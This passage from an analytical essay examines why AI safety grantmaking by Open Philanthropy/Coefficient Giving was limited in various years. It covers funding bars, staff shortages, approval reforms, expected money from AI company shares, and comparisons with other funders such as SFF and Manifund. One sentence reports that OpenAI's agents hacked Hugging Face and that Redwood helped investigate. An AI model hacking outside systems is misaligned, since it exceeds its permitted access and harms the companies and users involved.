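The losses may also have worsened the staff shortage. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy was about to advertise for someone to lead its work on lead poisoning, but waited because it did not know how the review would affect its budgets. Berger gave no similar example from AI. The big AI hiring round opened that September, months after the pause ended, and uncertainty about budgets could have contributed to the delay. But Muehlhauser thought he should have started expanding his team by 2021, when money was plentiful, so the losses at most prolonged a shortage that already existed.

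### How a higher bar leaves money unspent

A funder giving away a fortune over decades has to compare each grant with what the same money could do later or elsewhere. Its funding bar is its estimate of how much good that alternative would do per dollar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder has $500 million in cash and can find $300 million of projects that would do at least 10 units of good per dollar. If it expects a saved dollar to eventually do 10 units, it should spend the $300 million and keep the rest. If it instead expects 20, it should turn down the projects that would do less than that, even though it has the cash and its staff may have time to spare.

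How much spending falls when the bar rises depends on how much of the money goes to projects just above the old bar. If projects scoring between 10 and 20 receive $225 million of the $300 million, doubling the bar from 10 to 20 cuts spending by three-quarters. If they receive only $75 million, spending falls by a quarter.

Berger argued that most opportunities in global health clustered around the bar, while in catastrophic risks some were far above it and others far below. If he was right, the higher bar removed only a modest part of the funder's possible AI spending. But how much AI grants vary in value is a matter of judgement, because nobody can measure their results the way GiveWell measures the effect of bed nets.

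One grant that no longer met the bar was for Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford. Open Philanthropy had helped buy it before FTX collapsed, and later asked for it to be sold. Berger regretted the harm to other people's reputations more than the money. He thought that if all of a funder's past grants still looked worthwhile after its expected funding halved, the funder had been too cautious.

### Were there enough good projects?

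In the same review, Berger estimated that the supply of catastrophic-risk projects above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year because more people were joining the field, though he said growth might be slowing. At 50% a year, the supply would double in about 21 months. He planned to double spending more slowly, over a few years. Doubling in three years, for example, takes growth of 26% a year.

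AI commitments then rose about sixfold in two years. At 50% a year, the supply of projects would have grown only 2.25 times. If supply grew at that rate and the bar stayed fixed, Open Philanthropy must have been funding less than 38% of the projects above the bar in 2024 (2.25 ÷ 6), and extra grantmakers could have found the rest.

Yet Favaloro's search around that time found few excellent technical grants. Both can be true only if most of the missing projects had not yet been proposed, the supply grew much faster than Berger estimated, or the funding bar fell.

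There is good evidence that many projects had not yet been developed into proposals. In Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, Berger wrote that many of its best grants were far above the funding bar, but that staff first had to recruit a founder or in effect incubate the organization. Neither a lower bar nor a larger budget would have produced those grants.

Established grantees could also propose more than they had been. In Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post, Oehlsen described encouraging them to plan for more computing power and for salaries high enough to attract top researchers. A group that expects $2 million has little reason to write a plan for $20 million, so funders who look for ready proposals will miss what it could do with the larger sum.

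The other difficulty was the funder's opinion of the projects it did see. In March 2025 Berger admitted to disappointment with past technical grants, and that disappointment had the same effect as a higher bar. If the bar is 20, a proposal that looks worth 25 passes. But if poor past results lead the funder to mark down all technical research by a third, the same proposal scores about 17 and fails, even though the project, the cash and the number of staff have not changed.

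Berger later thought the funder had been too slow to revise this opinion, so the apparent shortage of good technical projects in 2023 and 2024 was probably due in part to the funder undervaluing them. A new grantmaker could have corrected this only by changing senior colleagues' minds. Cotra had been much more optimistic in 2023, so evidently not everyone shared the disappointment.

The growth in 2025 supports Berger's revised opinion, since Mendel thought the good done per dollar had not fallen. But it will take years to find out whether the 2025 grants achieved more than the ones that disappointed Berger, and he acknowledged at the time that the expansion might not succeed.

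Security was a clearer case of too few staff. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy recognized early that protecting AI models from theft was important, but that for several years nobody on staff was clearly responsible for it.

### What Good Ventures would not fund

Donors can also refuse to fund work that their advisers recommend. In March 2024 Berger wrote that Tuna and Moskovitz had become more involved, and that some decisions staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's views. A year later he warned that the division of grants between causes was further than it had once been from what the leadership would recommend without constraints, partly because other donors had their own preferences.

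In January 2025 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, listed several kinds of work that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. The list included many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could be sentient, and organizations linked to the rationalist community, such as the forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It also included many think tanks outside the United States, because they did not want to appear influenced by an American funder. As a private foundation, Good Ventures cannot pay for election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying.

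Some of this was AI safety work. Muehlhauser said right-of-centre policy groups received few grants because there were few strong opportunities. He also confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some of these groups' advocacy, so his team recommended that work to other donors. A critic in the same discussion replied that those donors turned down most of what Open Philanthropy sent them, which discouraged people from founding such groups. If the critic is right, Good Ventures' restrictions may have caused some of the shortage Muehlhauser described.

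The funder has also estimated that the AI grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI grant from Good Ventures. The estimate is meant to attract donors, which gives the funder a reason to set it high. But even the lower end implies that Good Ventures passed over better grants than some it made.

These restrictions kept particular groups short of money, and they probably mattered most in American policy work. They do not explain low technical spending in 2024 well, because Todd's list did not include mainstream technical research.

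### A donor that wanted to give faster

Good Ventures' available assets rose by roughly 50% between the end of 2023 and December 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). If they began that period about a quarter below their 2021 level, they ended it about an eighth above that level. AI giving grew sixfold, but it would have grown by only about half if it had remained a fixed share of those assets.

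Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) said that Good Ventures, its main donor, had "long preferred to spend faster" and that Coefficient Giving was now deferring to this preference more because it expected more money to arrive. Donor reluctance therefore did not limit spending in earlier years. Staff capacity was not the only limit either, since Coefficient Giving had been recommending a slower pace than Good Ventures wanted.

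The same July announcement shows how quickly giving can rise when a funder has somewhere to send the money. Within seven months, Coefficient Giving increased its 2026 allocation to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion and lowered its funding bar for global health from about 2,000 to about 1,000. It needed few extra staff because GiveWell chooses the grants, whereas AI safety had no outside evaluator of that size.

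Coefficient Giving increased its global health giving in 2026 mainly because it expected more money to be available, but shorter AI timelines also contributed. It reasoned that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so rich that global health charities would need less money later. The size of the increase therefore reflects more than the change in available money.

Coefficient Giving did not announce a similar cut to its funding bar for AI. According to a forum post by Dalva, Moskovitz confirmed that budgets were "surging" in every category. But in September Oehlsen still expected to turn down many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on the most important bets.

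Money also remained limited. In Coefficient Giving's March letter, Berger wrote that funding still fell "well short of the opportunity set" across all the funder's causes, and that some budget decisions remained zero-sum. Global health could absorb almost any amount, so an extra dollar for AI could have been spent there instead.

### Shares that nobody can sell yet

Much of the future money Coefficient Giving expected was held in shares of AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. Berger told Smith that this could mean around $40 billion a year if the owners gave away a tenth annually, but that he had "basically no idea" how much of it Coefficient Giving would direct.

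Anthropic listed in November at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its shares closed 17% higher on the first day, even though American stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By 23 November they had fallen to $87.64, losing about two-thirds of that gain. The table shows what donors had promised by then, using figures from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

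| Source | Approximate value | Earliest likely use | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable | Company has already contributed the shares |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $70 billion | Mostly spring 2027 | Pledged; money may then sit in donor-advised funds |
| Seven co-founders' pledges | $112 billion at the listing price | Some in spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 | Revocable and not legally binding |

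The first two sources together were worth about $144 billion. A $1 change in the share price changes that total by about $1.6 billion, which is more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in any year before 2026.

Little of this money is certain to reach AI safety. Anthropic's early gifts went to a food bank, a winter shelter and other charities in the San Francisco area. It also committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs and gave $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that many employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until spring. The new shareholders therefore cannot have paid for much of Coefficient Giving's growth in 2026, although the prospect of their money encouraged it to spend sooner.

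Tuna and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson said they had moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Nobody has named the nonprofit, so it is unclear how far the couple's own giving depends on Anthropic's share price.

Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on what investors think those companies are worth. If the price fell by half from its November level, the first two sources would still hold about $72 billion, far more than anyone now gives to AI safety. The greater danger is to organizations that expand before the money arrives. Redwood's two-year grant and Epoch AI's three-year grant come up for renewal in about 2028 and 2029. If AI shares have crashed by then, Coefficient Giving might have to raise its bar at the same time as grantees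 that have grown much larger ask for more. FTX's grantees had a similar problem in 2022, after planning around promises that FTX never kept.

If the money arrives, the supply of projects may become the tighter limit. In *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving asked whether there would be enough "concrete, fundable plans" and leaders to carry them out. It was discussing global health, where such plans are easier to find than in AI safety.

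### The binding constraint, year by year

| Period | Money | Bar and projects | What most limited AI grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to autumn 2022 | Plentiful until assets fell | Bar lower while FTX was giving | Staff |
| Late 2022 to early 2023 | Assets down by half, FTX gone | New commitments mostly paused | Money |
| Rest of 2023 | Partly recovered | Higher bar | Staff |
| 2024 | Still recovering | Few technical projects ready, low opinion of past grants | Projects and judgement for technical work, staff for governance |
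| 2025 | Above the 2021 level by December | Better opinion of technical research | Staff |
| 2026 | Donor eager, much more expected | Existing grantees asked to plan bigger | Staff and founders |

The conclusion for 2024 is the least certain. A larger technical team might have found or created the missing projects, as Favaloro's team did a year later, in which case staff were the underlying limit. But the leaders would not expand the team until they thought more highly of technical research, and Berger's account suggests that they were slow to reach that view.

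Money may also have mattered more in 2026 than the table implies. Coefficient Giving wrote in July that its expectations of future funding had "shifted a lot in just a few months". A funding round in February had valued Anthropic at $380 billion, about a quarter of what it was worth when it listed in November. The AI spending forecast therefore jumped that spring while the leaders' expectations of future money were probably rising fast. The division was also changing how it approved grants at the time, and the budget figures alone cannot separate these two possible causes.

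## What happened when approval procedures changed

The funder changed its approval procedures twice as its AI spending grew, first for one call for proposals in 2025 and then across the GCR division in 2026. If the same staff could commit much more money afterwards, the old procedures caused part of the earlier capacity shortage, and better ones could have eased it without hiring.

The original procedures were cautious. Under a rule from 2016, a programme officer could use at most 10% of a portfolio for "discretionary" grants, which needed only basic checks. For any other grant, Karnofsky and Tuna had to be able to imagine supporting it if they knew more. Open Philanthropy told applicants in an early guide that the investigator would write up the case for a grant for colleagues to discuss, and would examine larger grants more closely.

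### The 2025 call for technical research

Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy's technical team opened a call for proposals through which it planned to spend about $40 million over five months, with most grants between $50,000 and $5 million. According to its *Request for Proposals*, applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest and could expect an answer within two weeks. The team then asked promising applicants for a full proposal. For a small grant, that proposal and a short video call would probably be enough. Larger grants needed more discussion, but the team aimed to decide within about two months.

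Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter that the organization had also changed its approval process for this call so the team could move faster. He didn't describe the change, but he said other teams were considering something similar.

The technical team's three investigators made more than 200 grants that year, which left each about three and a half working days per grant, including time spent on rejected applications. It is unclear how much of the year's growth came through the call. Its planned $40 million equals about a third of the $111 million increase in technical grants, but the team had more money available if the applications were good and may have spent well over the plan. However, the $36 million grant to Redwood was far above the call's usual range and was probably made separately.

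The call also tested demand for funding. The team described it as "partly an experiment" and told researchers to have a low bar for applying. Favaloro's earlier search had found few grants that were ready to make, so many of the researchers funded in 2025 evidently had no proposal until the team asked for them.

A faster procedure would not have been enough without new staff. Cotra had held back a similar call in 2023 because she could not have handled the replies. Mendel joined only in November 2024, according to his Coefficient Giving staff profile, *Jake Mendel*. Even with him, the team said its list of 21 research areas leaned towards subjects its evaluators already knew. Shorter forms and fewer approvals save time, but they don't help a grantmaker judge an unfamiliar field. The team also warned that anyone who applied after the April deadline would wait longer, because most of the staff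 had moved on to later stages.

### The 2026 reform

In spring 2026 George Rosenfeld, deputy director of the GCR division, and Ryan Fugate led a project to speed up the division's grantmaking. Oehlsen wrote in Coefficient Giving's September post that grantmakers now do shorter investigations and skip some steps that used to cause delays, especially when a grant is clearly above the bar. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator.

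The reform therefore dealt directly with the shortage of senior approvers' time. It should also have shortened the write-ups that junior staff prepared for them.

The two fastest decisions that Coefficient Giving and its grantees have described look very quick beside its usual times.

| Procedure or grant | Time to a decision | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Typical grant, April 2026 | One to three months | Varies |
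| Complex or multi-year grant, April 2026 | Four to six months | Varies |
| 2025 technical call | Two weeks for a first reply, then about two months | $50,000 to $5 million |
| Resolution, 2026 | Six weeks | $160 million |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute, 2026 | 12 days | $10 million |

Resolution, a nonprofit formerly called Sequent, wants to use AI systems to speed up theoretical alignment research. It reported in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Of the $160 million, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving could decide quickly because it left the decision on about a third of the money for later.

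Resolution will also regrant a small part of the money to other researchers and to shared infrastructure, which shifts some grantmaking work away from Coefficient Giving. That helps a funder that cannot fill its own posts, although Berger had written in March that moving grantmakers from a funder's staff to a grantee's was not necessarily a big gain in efficiency.

Tsimerman is a mathematician at the University of Toronto. Hemmadi (2026) reported that he won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in July and then took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In September he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which will try to measure the risks of AI precisely. Twelve days after its first conversation with him, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million.

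These cases show how quickly the division can make a grant when it badly wants to. They are weaker evidence about ordinary applicants, who don't have a Fields Medal as proof of their ability. A short wait also doesn't prove that the grant took little work. Three people working only on one grant for 12 days may spend more hours on it than one person spends over two months, while other applicants wait longer.

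### Berger's forecast and the outcome

In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not "increase dramatically in 2026". The organization had committed $351 million the year before, and by September it was on course for more than $1 billion. Berger hoped that giving would rise but gave no figure, so his warning isn't a precise baseline. Still, he evidently didn't think an increase of about $650 million was assured.

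New staff could have contributed only a modest part of that increase within six months. If four technical recruits had started as soon as Berger published his letter and had performed at Muehlhauser's lower estimate for a first year, together they would have moved $60 million by September, or about 9% of the increase.

Hiring can explain even less of the surprise than that suggests. Berger knew about the technical round when he wrote, and he planned to hire about 70 people across the organization that year, so his warning already allowed for new staff. New hires could explain the gap only if they arrived sooner or moved more money than he expected. Caleb Watney, who leads AI policy work in Washington and was the most senior recruit Oehlsen mentioned, had joined only recently when she wrote in September.

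Larger grants explain more of the increase. Oehlsen described grants of $160 million to Resolution, more than $70 million to Redwood and $68 million to Epoch AI. These total almost $300 million, or 46% of the increase if all three count towards 2026. Without the conditional part of Resolution's grant, the share is 38%. Mendel and Muehlhauser each recommended one of the two renewals with a colleague, and both had joined the staff well before 2026.

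A $70 million grant takes more thought than a $7 million one, but not ten times as much. Jay K, a commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, pointed out that a funder's legal and operating costs rise roughly with the number of its grants, whatever their size.

Faster approval probably made less difference to the annual total than the examples suggest. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported the grant on 10 July as that week's news, so the first conversation must have happened by about the end of May. Under the old timetable of four to six months for a complex grant, approval would have come between late September and late November, and the money would still have counted towards 2026. The reform could raise the year's total only by letting staff finish more grants, and Oehlsen gave no count of the division's grants for 2026.

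The July report also suggests that the $352 million committed in August excluded Resolution's grant, unless Coefficient Giving recorded it late. If the grant was excluded, the August figure reflects a broader burst of grantmaking.

Other things changed between March and September. Resolution dates only from June, so Berger could not have counted on it. The leaders' timelines had shortened, and they expected far more money from AI company shares. Global health giving, which does not go through the GCR division, rose sharply. Staff had begun using AI tools to help with write-ups and cost-effectiveness calculations, though Berger described this in March as "early days".

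The before-and-after comparison indicates that existing staff could commit far more money than their chief executive had counted on in March, once they had large projects to fund and leaders willing to approve them. Some of the earlier shortage of "capacity" must therefore have come from the size of grants and the number of checks. The public figures cannot show how much of the increase came from the shorter checks.

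### Looking for founders

The governance team was taking on active grantmaking, which is slower, while the division was trying to move money faster. Muehlhauser had closed the team's open call for proposals by May 2026 to make time for active grantmaking, though he said he would rather have had enough staff for both.

The call had let the team find grants with fairly little staff time. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* described a short first form, a three-week target for replies, and typical initial grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Coefficient Giving had already limited the call to work with major relevance to catastrophic risks from AI. Closing it meant giving up projects the team could have funded, which is more convincing evidence of a staff shortage than a sentence in a job advert. But closing it was also a choice about how to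 use the staff, and the team would have granted more money per hour of staff time by keeping the call open.

Muehlhauser accepted that both founders and grantmakers were scarce, but thought grantmakers could find more founders by searching longer. He said much of his team's success had come from people outside its own networks.

He had also tried to divide the labour by advertising, in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, for recruiters who would search for founders on the grantmakers' behalf. He offered $5,000 for a successful referral, and expected too few qualified applicants even for these posts.

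In September 2026 Coefficient Giving tried to attract founders through its own open call, Project Tailwind. *About Project Tailwind* also describes finding them through talent scouts, a referral bounty, direct outreach, and pitch days run with other organizations. Much of this shifts the search to people who are not grantmakers.

The rules also protect staff time. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns applicants that they may get no reply. In the 2025 technical call, the organization had promised everyone an answer within two weeks. Software now rejects ideas that have no direct connection to catastrophic AI risk and submissions that appear to be AI-generated, and the organization may close the call if it receives too many submissions. The strongest candidates can go straight to a short pitch meeting, after which staff aim to decide quickly.

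Tailwind has three levels of funding. A founder can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to launch an organization, and from $20 million to more than $200 million to expand it. A founder whose idea goes well can apply for the next level after only three months. The early grants partly replace investigation, because the funder sees what a founder does with a small sum. The funder still needs staff to follow that work, and successful founders will soon return with larger requests.

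The project also takes experienced people away from ordinary grants. Mendel, one of the three technical investigators in 2025, now works on special projects for short timelines. He is probably the "Jake" who signed Tailwind's introduction with Oehlsen and Fugate. Tailwind is too new to show whether an open call can find good founders with less staff time than headhunting.

### Rigour against speed

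In late May 2026, forum commenter Buhl suggested that Coefficient Giving was short of grantmakers partly because it asked so much of them. From the outside, it seemed to Buhl that they spent a lot of time forming their own detailed opinions about each grant. Buhl asked why the funder should hire more people instead of accepting less rigorous investigations.

Buhl guessed that the answer was active grantmaking, which might produce much better grants than a quick look at incoming proposals. But Buhl, who had done some work at an incubator, doubted this too, because it is hard to pass on a vision for an organization and hard to find a talented person who isn't already doing something equally useful. In Buhl's experience, founding one organization yourself usually does more good than getting other people to found a couple.

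Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, made a related argument. He estimated that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and about 50 were full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker. Many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and need no grants. He thought a grantmaker should be able to handle more than 28 people, particularly since renewing a grant to a group like Redwood should mostly mean reading its plans and approving them.

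A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who posts as cb agreed that some renewals were very quick, but said staff spent longer on others because they helped the grantee make important hires, rethink its strategy or expand into new areas. For example, Abbey Chaver had worked closely with Heron AI Security on a list of urgent security problems and on new programmes to address them. cb also questioned Abramovitch's ratio, since one purpose of grantmaking is to bring in people who don't yet work on AI safety. Abramovitch was not persuaded, and thought that if money was plentiful and projects were scarce, some grantmakers might do more good by running projects themselves.

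Muehlhauser gave a more direct defence of careful investigation. He said he had specific information about some groups supported by the Survival and Flourishing Fund that made him pessimistic, and he wondered whether people with more time and context would have made the same grants. Such checks are valuable when they can reverse a decision, but he could not share the information, so outsiders cannot tell how often that happens.

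The defence is stronger for work that changes a project than for checks that only confirm a decision to fund it. A quicker approval procedure could not have replaced the conversations in which Mendel encouraged Jason Gross to think bigger. But Oehlsen's team cut steps mainly for grants that were clearly above the funding bar, where further checking was least likely to change the decision. If the funder could drop those steps in 2026 without much harm, it could probably have dropped many of them in 2023, when Cotra was turning away work.

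Hazell, who had by then left Coefficient Giving, replied to Buhl on 29 June that AI safety funders in general were already asking for less rigorous investigations than a year before, though he stressed that this was only his impression. He did not try to settle whether hiring or lower rigour was better. His impression fits Oehlsen's account of her own division, and it means that critics of the older standard may be objecting to one that funders no longer apply.

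Demand for staff continued after the standard was loosened. Aaron Scher found that demand hard to assess, and wrote in July that almost everyone thinks they need more capacity. He thought funders had plenty of money but few obviously strong applicants, so the value of another grantmaker depended on whether active grantmaking worked. Muehlhauser had reported "strong success" with active grantmaking, but Scher wanted much more evidence before he would consider taking a grantmaking job. He suspected that ordinary programmes to bring people into the field might be a better use of the money.

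### Evidence on the quality of grants

The best evidence that faster grantmaking kept its quality is Mendel's judgement that the good done per dollar stayed about the same while technical grants tripled in 2025. He knew the grants well, but he was assessing his own team's work within months of the decisions.

An older study, Open Philanthropy's review of its own predictions about grants, bears on how much careful investigation can achieve. *Open Philanthropy*, a wiki page of passages from the blog Astral Codex Ten, briefly summarizes the results. Staff were very well calibrated, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. But their accuracy, though better than chance, was not very impressive. A forecaster who gives every grant the average chance of success can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell good grants from bad ones.

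If months of investigation gave staff only a modest ability to predict results, cutting some of that work may make little difference. However, the predictions may have concerned narrow milestones rather than a grant's overall value, and an investigation can prevent a harmful grant or improve a plan. Another commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, cited the funder's grant to OpenAI as a reason for care, saying it looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. A longer investigation might not have prevented that mistake, because the outcome depended on how the company developed over many years.

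Some grantees have done work that others found useful. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to investigate, as Stan reported. This suggests Coefficient Giving was right to support Redwood, but it began doing so long before the 2026 reform.

In an early result described in *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026), a Resolution researcher directed AI agents to translate a major theorem in geometry, the resolution of singularities, into a form that a computer can check. The work took about a week and cost an estimated $135,000. Resolution hopes to build on it to study why AI models behave as they do in situations they were not trained on. The result shows that the organization can do difficult mathematics quickly, but it does not yet show that the mathematics will make AI safer.

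Tsimerman's institute plans to bypass academic peer review to publish faster, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. This will make the institute harder for outsiders to judge. The funder and the grantee have both cut back on outside checks to save time, so someone will have to assess the results later.

Coefficient Giving could test its new procedure without waiting years for research results. It could take a random sample of grants that one colleague had approved, investigate them as fully as it once would have, and count how many it would have rejected or substantially changed. A low count would suggest that the old checks had mostly used up scarce staff time, while a high count would support the leaders' view that they needed more grantmakers to do the work properly.

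## Comparisons with other funders

Several other funders make AI safety grants with few or no full-time grantmakers. If those grants are nearly as good as Coefficient Giving's, a funder can direct large sums without a large permanent staff, and the grantmaker shortage that Coefficient Giving's leaders describe comes partly from how they chose to work.

### A fund with temporary evaluators

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. For each round it invites a panel of temporary evaluators, called recommenders. In 2025 twelve of them recommended grants worth $34.33 million, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). About $29 million of that went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

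"S-process" is short for "simulation process." Each recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant, and Tallinn decides how much money each recommender controls. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) explained in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that software then has the recommenders take turns giving $1,000 to whichever applicant is highest on their own list at that moment, until the budgets run out.

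Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recommender values the first $100,000 to one group at 10 units per dollar and any further money at 2, and values all money to a second group at 5. The software sends the first group $100,000 and then switches to the second. Recommenders discuss applications in a few three-hour meetings but don't have to agree, so one enthusiastic recommender can get an applicant funded. Nobody has to write up the case for a senior approver, a task that takes up much of a grantmaker's time at Coefficient Giving.

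A separate group of "speculators" can approve small grants before the round, and an applicant normally needs one of these grants to be considered. In a reply posted under *SFF is very suboptimal*, the organization that runs the fund said that speculators approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026.

That post is a critique by Zach, a recommender in the 2026 round. The fund had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but he found that the required tasks took much longer. If the twelve recommenders in 2025 spent 100 hours each (a guess), they worked 1,200 hours in total, or two-thirds of an 1,800-hour working year. The fund would then have recommended about $51 million per full-time year of evaluation, almost exactly what each of Coefficient Giving's three technical investigators averaged that year. At 30 hours each, the figure would be about $172 million.

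The number of recommenders had little to do with how much the fund gave. It used twelve in both 2024 and 2025, while the money distributed through its main round rose from $19.86 million to $34.92 million. In 2025, the three recommenders on its "Freedom" track, which looks for ways to avoid concentrations of power, allocated $13.99 million, although the fund had estimated $2–4 million. The three on the "Fairness" track allocated $1.8 million. The Freedom track allocated more because Tallinn chose to give it more money, not because its recommenders had proportionally more time.

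The Survival and Flourishing Fund could have given more in its 2025 round without further evaluation. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists where another $5 million or $15 million would have gone. The fund's software calculated these allocations from estimates the recommenders had already made. The extra $15 million would have raised the round's total by more than 40%.

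The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was therefore limited by money, and flexible staffing did not make its giving grow as Coefficient Giving's did. The totals in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to about $42 million in 2023, including $9.6 million that another programme, Lightspeed Grants, organized, and about $24 million in 2024. For 2026, SFF expected to distribute $20–40 million, some of it for climate change and animal welfare.

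### What the recommenders thought of the results

Mowshowitz compared evaluating charities to blitz chess. He had well over 100 to evaluate in 2024, read most applications once, and rarely spent more than an hour on the phone with an applicant. He was most confident when someone he trusted vouched for a project or when he could check an impressive result himself. He knew that this favoured insiders, and he apologized to applicants whose projects he might have supported if he had had more time.

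Zach had about 200 applications to review in 2026 and thought he had read none of them in full. In *SFF is very suboptimal* he also complained that the software was faulty and that some colleagues' estimates did not reflect their views. One experienced recommender's figures initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. A recommender who thought these might be their own figures said they made more sense in context. Nobody on the panel was responsible for following an organization from one year to the next, and applicants waited five months for a decision.

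The fund's organizers corrected some of this. Recommenders had to skim all the applications but form opinions on only 50, and they could divide up the deeper investigations among themselves.

Despite his complaints, Zach called the fund "substantially net-positive" and guessed that its grants achieved more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget. If so, whether a richer funder should copy the fund depends roughly on the richer funder's bar, meaning the good a dollar would do if saved for later. Suppose a carefully chosen grant does 20 units of good per dollar and a hastily chosen one does 11. A funder short of staff should make the hasty grant if a saved dollar would do 10 units of good, but wait if it would do 15. The case for quick grantmaking is stronger when a funder expects AI to arrive soon, as long as waiting makes a saved dollar worth less.

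### Regranting and part-time managers

Manifund gives budgets to "regrantors", who decide independently what to support. It publishes everything and can complete a grant within days. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Manifund gave $6 million through 234 grants in 2025 with one full-time employee, an average of about $26,000 per grant.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, mostly to individuals and new projects. One of its managers investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and other managers may add scores. The fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, which has been as high as 2.9. Most of its managers have had other full-time jobs. It gave about $3 million in 2025, though the bulletin's figure is uncertain because the fund had not published a payout report for a long time. In 2026 the fund was reorganizing and warned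 of delays.

Funders need good judges whether they employ grantmakers or give regrantors a budget, and skilled people are short of time in either role. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders* called the quality of regrantors' choices "extremely variable" and observed that some regrantors with the best technical understanding made few grants.

A newer fund, Lightcone Commons, is trying to speed up the S-process. It planned four rounds a year, with the first round's recommendations due about two months after its deadline. Its early backers include Tallinn, the LTFF and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor. Moskovitz was therefore also willing to pay for temporary evaluators, although the fund expected to give only about $20 million in 2026.

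### Dollars per staff member

The table uses the bulletin's estimates, many of them best guesses. It divides both years' giving by the mid-2026 staff count, so the 2025 figures are too low for any funder that has hired since. The staff counts include people who do not evaluate grants and leave out temporary recommenders and regrantors.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Staff | Per staff member, 2025 | Per staff member, 2026 (expected) |
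|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 70 | $5.7 million | $14 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 13 | $4.6 million | $27 million |
| SFF | $35 million | 8 | $4.4 million | $3.8 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | 8 | $3.8 million | $13 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 2 | $5 million | $10 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | 1 | $6 million | $6 million |
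| LTFF | $3 million | 1 | $3 million | Gap |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | 2 | None | $125 million |

The funders that gave money in 2025 gave surprisingly similar amounts per staff member, $3–6 million, although some ran panels and others investigated each grant themselves. SFF's panel saves evaluators' time, but the fund still needs people to organize the rounds and build the software. In 2024 it advertised for an engineer at $250,000–$350,000 a year, more than Coefficient Giving's starting pay for most grantmakers.

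The 2026 figures differ much more, mainly because some funders have far more money to give. Longview advises wealthy donors, and the bulletin forecasts that its AI giving will grow almost sixfold in a year. Hiring alone could explain that only if Longview had just two or three people working on AI safety in 2025. Neither SFF's budget nor its giving per staff member is growing. Across these funders, giving per staff member therefore seems to depend more on how much money donors supply than on how the funder evaluates grants.

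The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the extreme case. The bulletin forecasts that the foundation's two-person AI resilience team will give $250 million in 2026. A funder can evidently give away that much with very few staff, but it is too early to tell whether the grants are good.

In Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, Berger compared it with a different group, other philanthropies of about its size for which staff could find data. He called it somewhat unusual in both moving more money and making many grants per staff member. It gave over $1 billion across all causes in 2025 with an average of perhaps 165 staff, or about $6 million per staff member. A couple of big funders moved a lot more, but they tended to do more regranting.

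These ratios make it hard to argue that Coefficient Giving is overstaffed compared with its peers, though those peers may also check grants more than they need to. Berger's objection to regranting, that it may only move grantmakers to someone else's payroll, is a good reason to distrust all of the ratios. For example, Manifund's $6 million per employee looks efficient because its regrantors are not employees.

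80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reported that other major funders also felt limited by a lack of staff, and that several worried about finding enough people to handle the money they expected. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, but the worry is plausible for a group like Longview, whose donors are supplying money much faster than it could train recruits.

### Why good organizations still lack money

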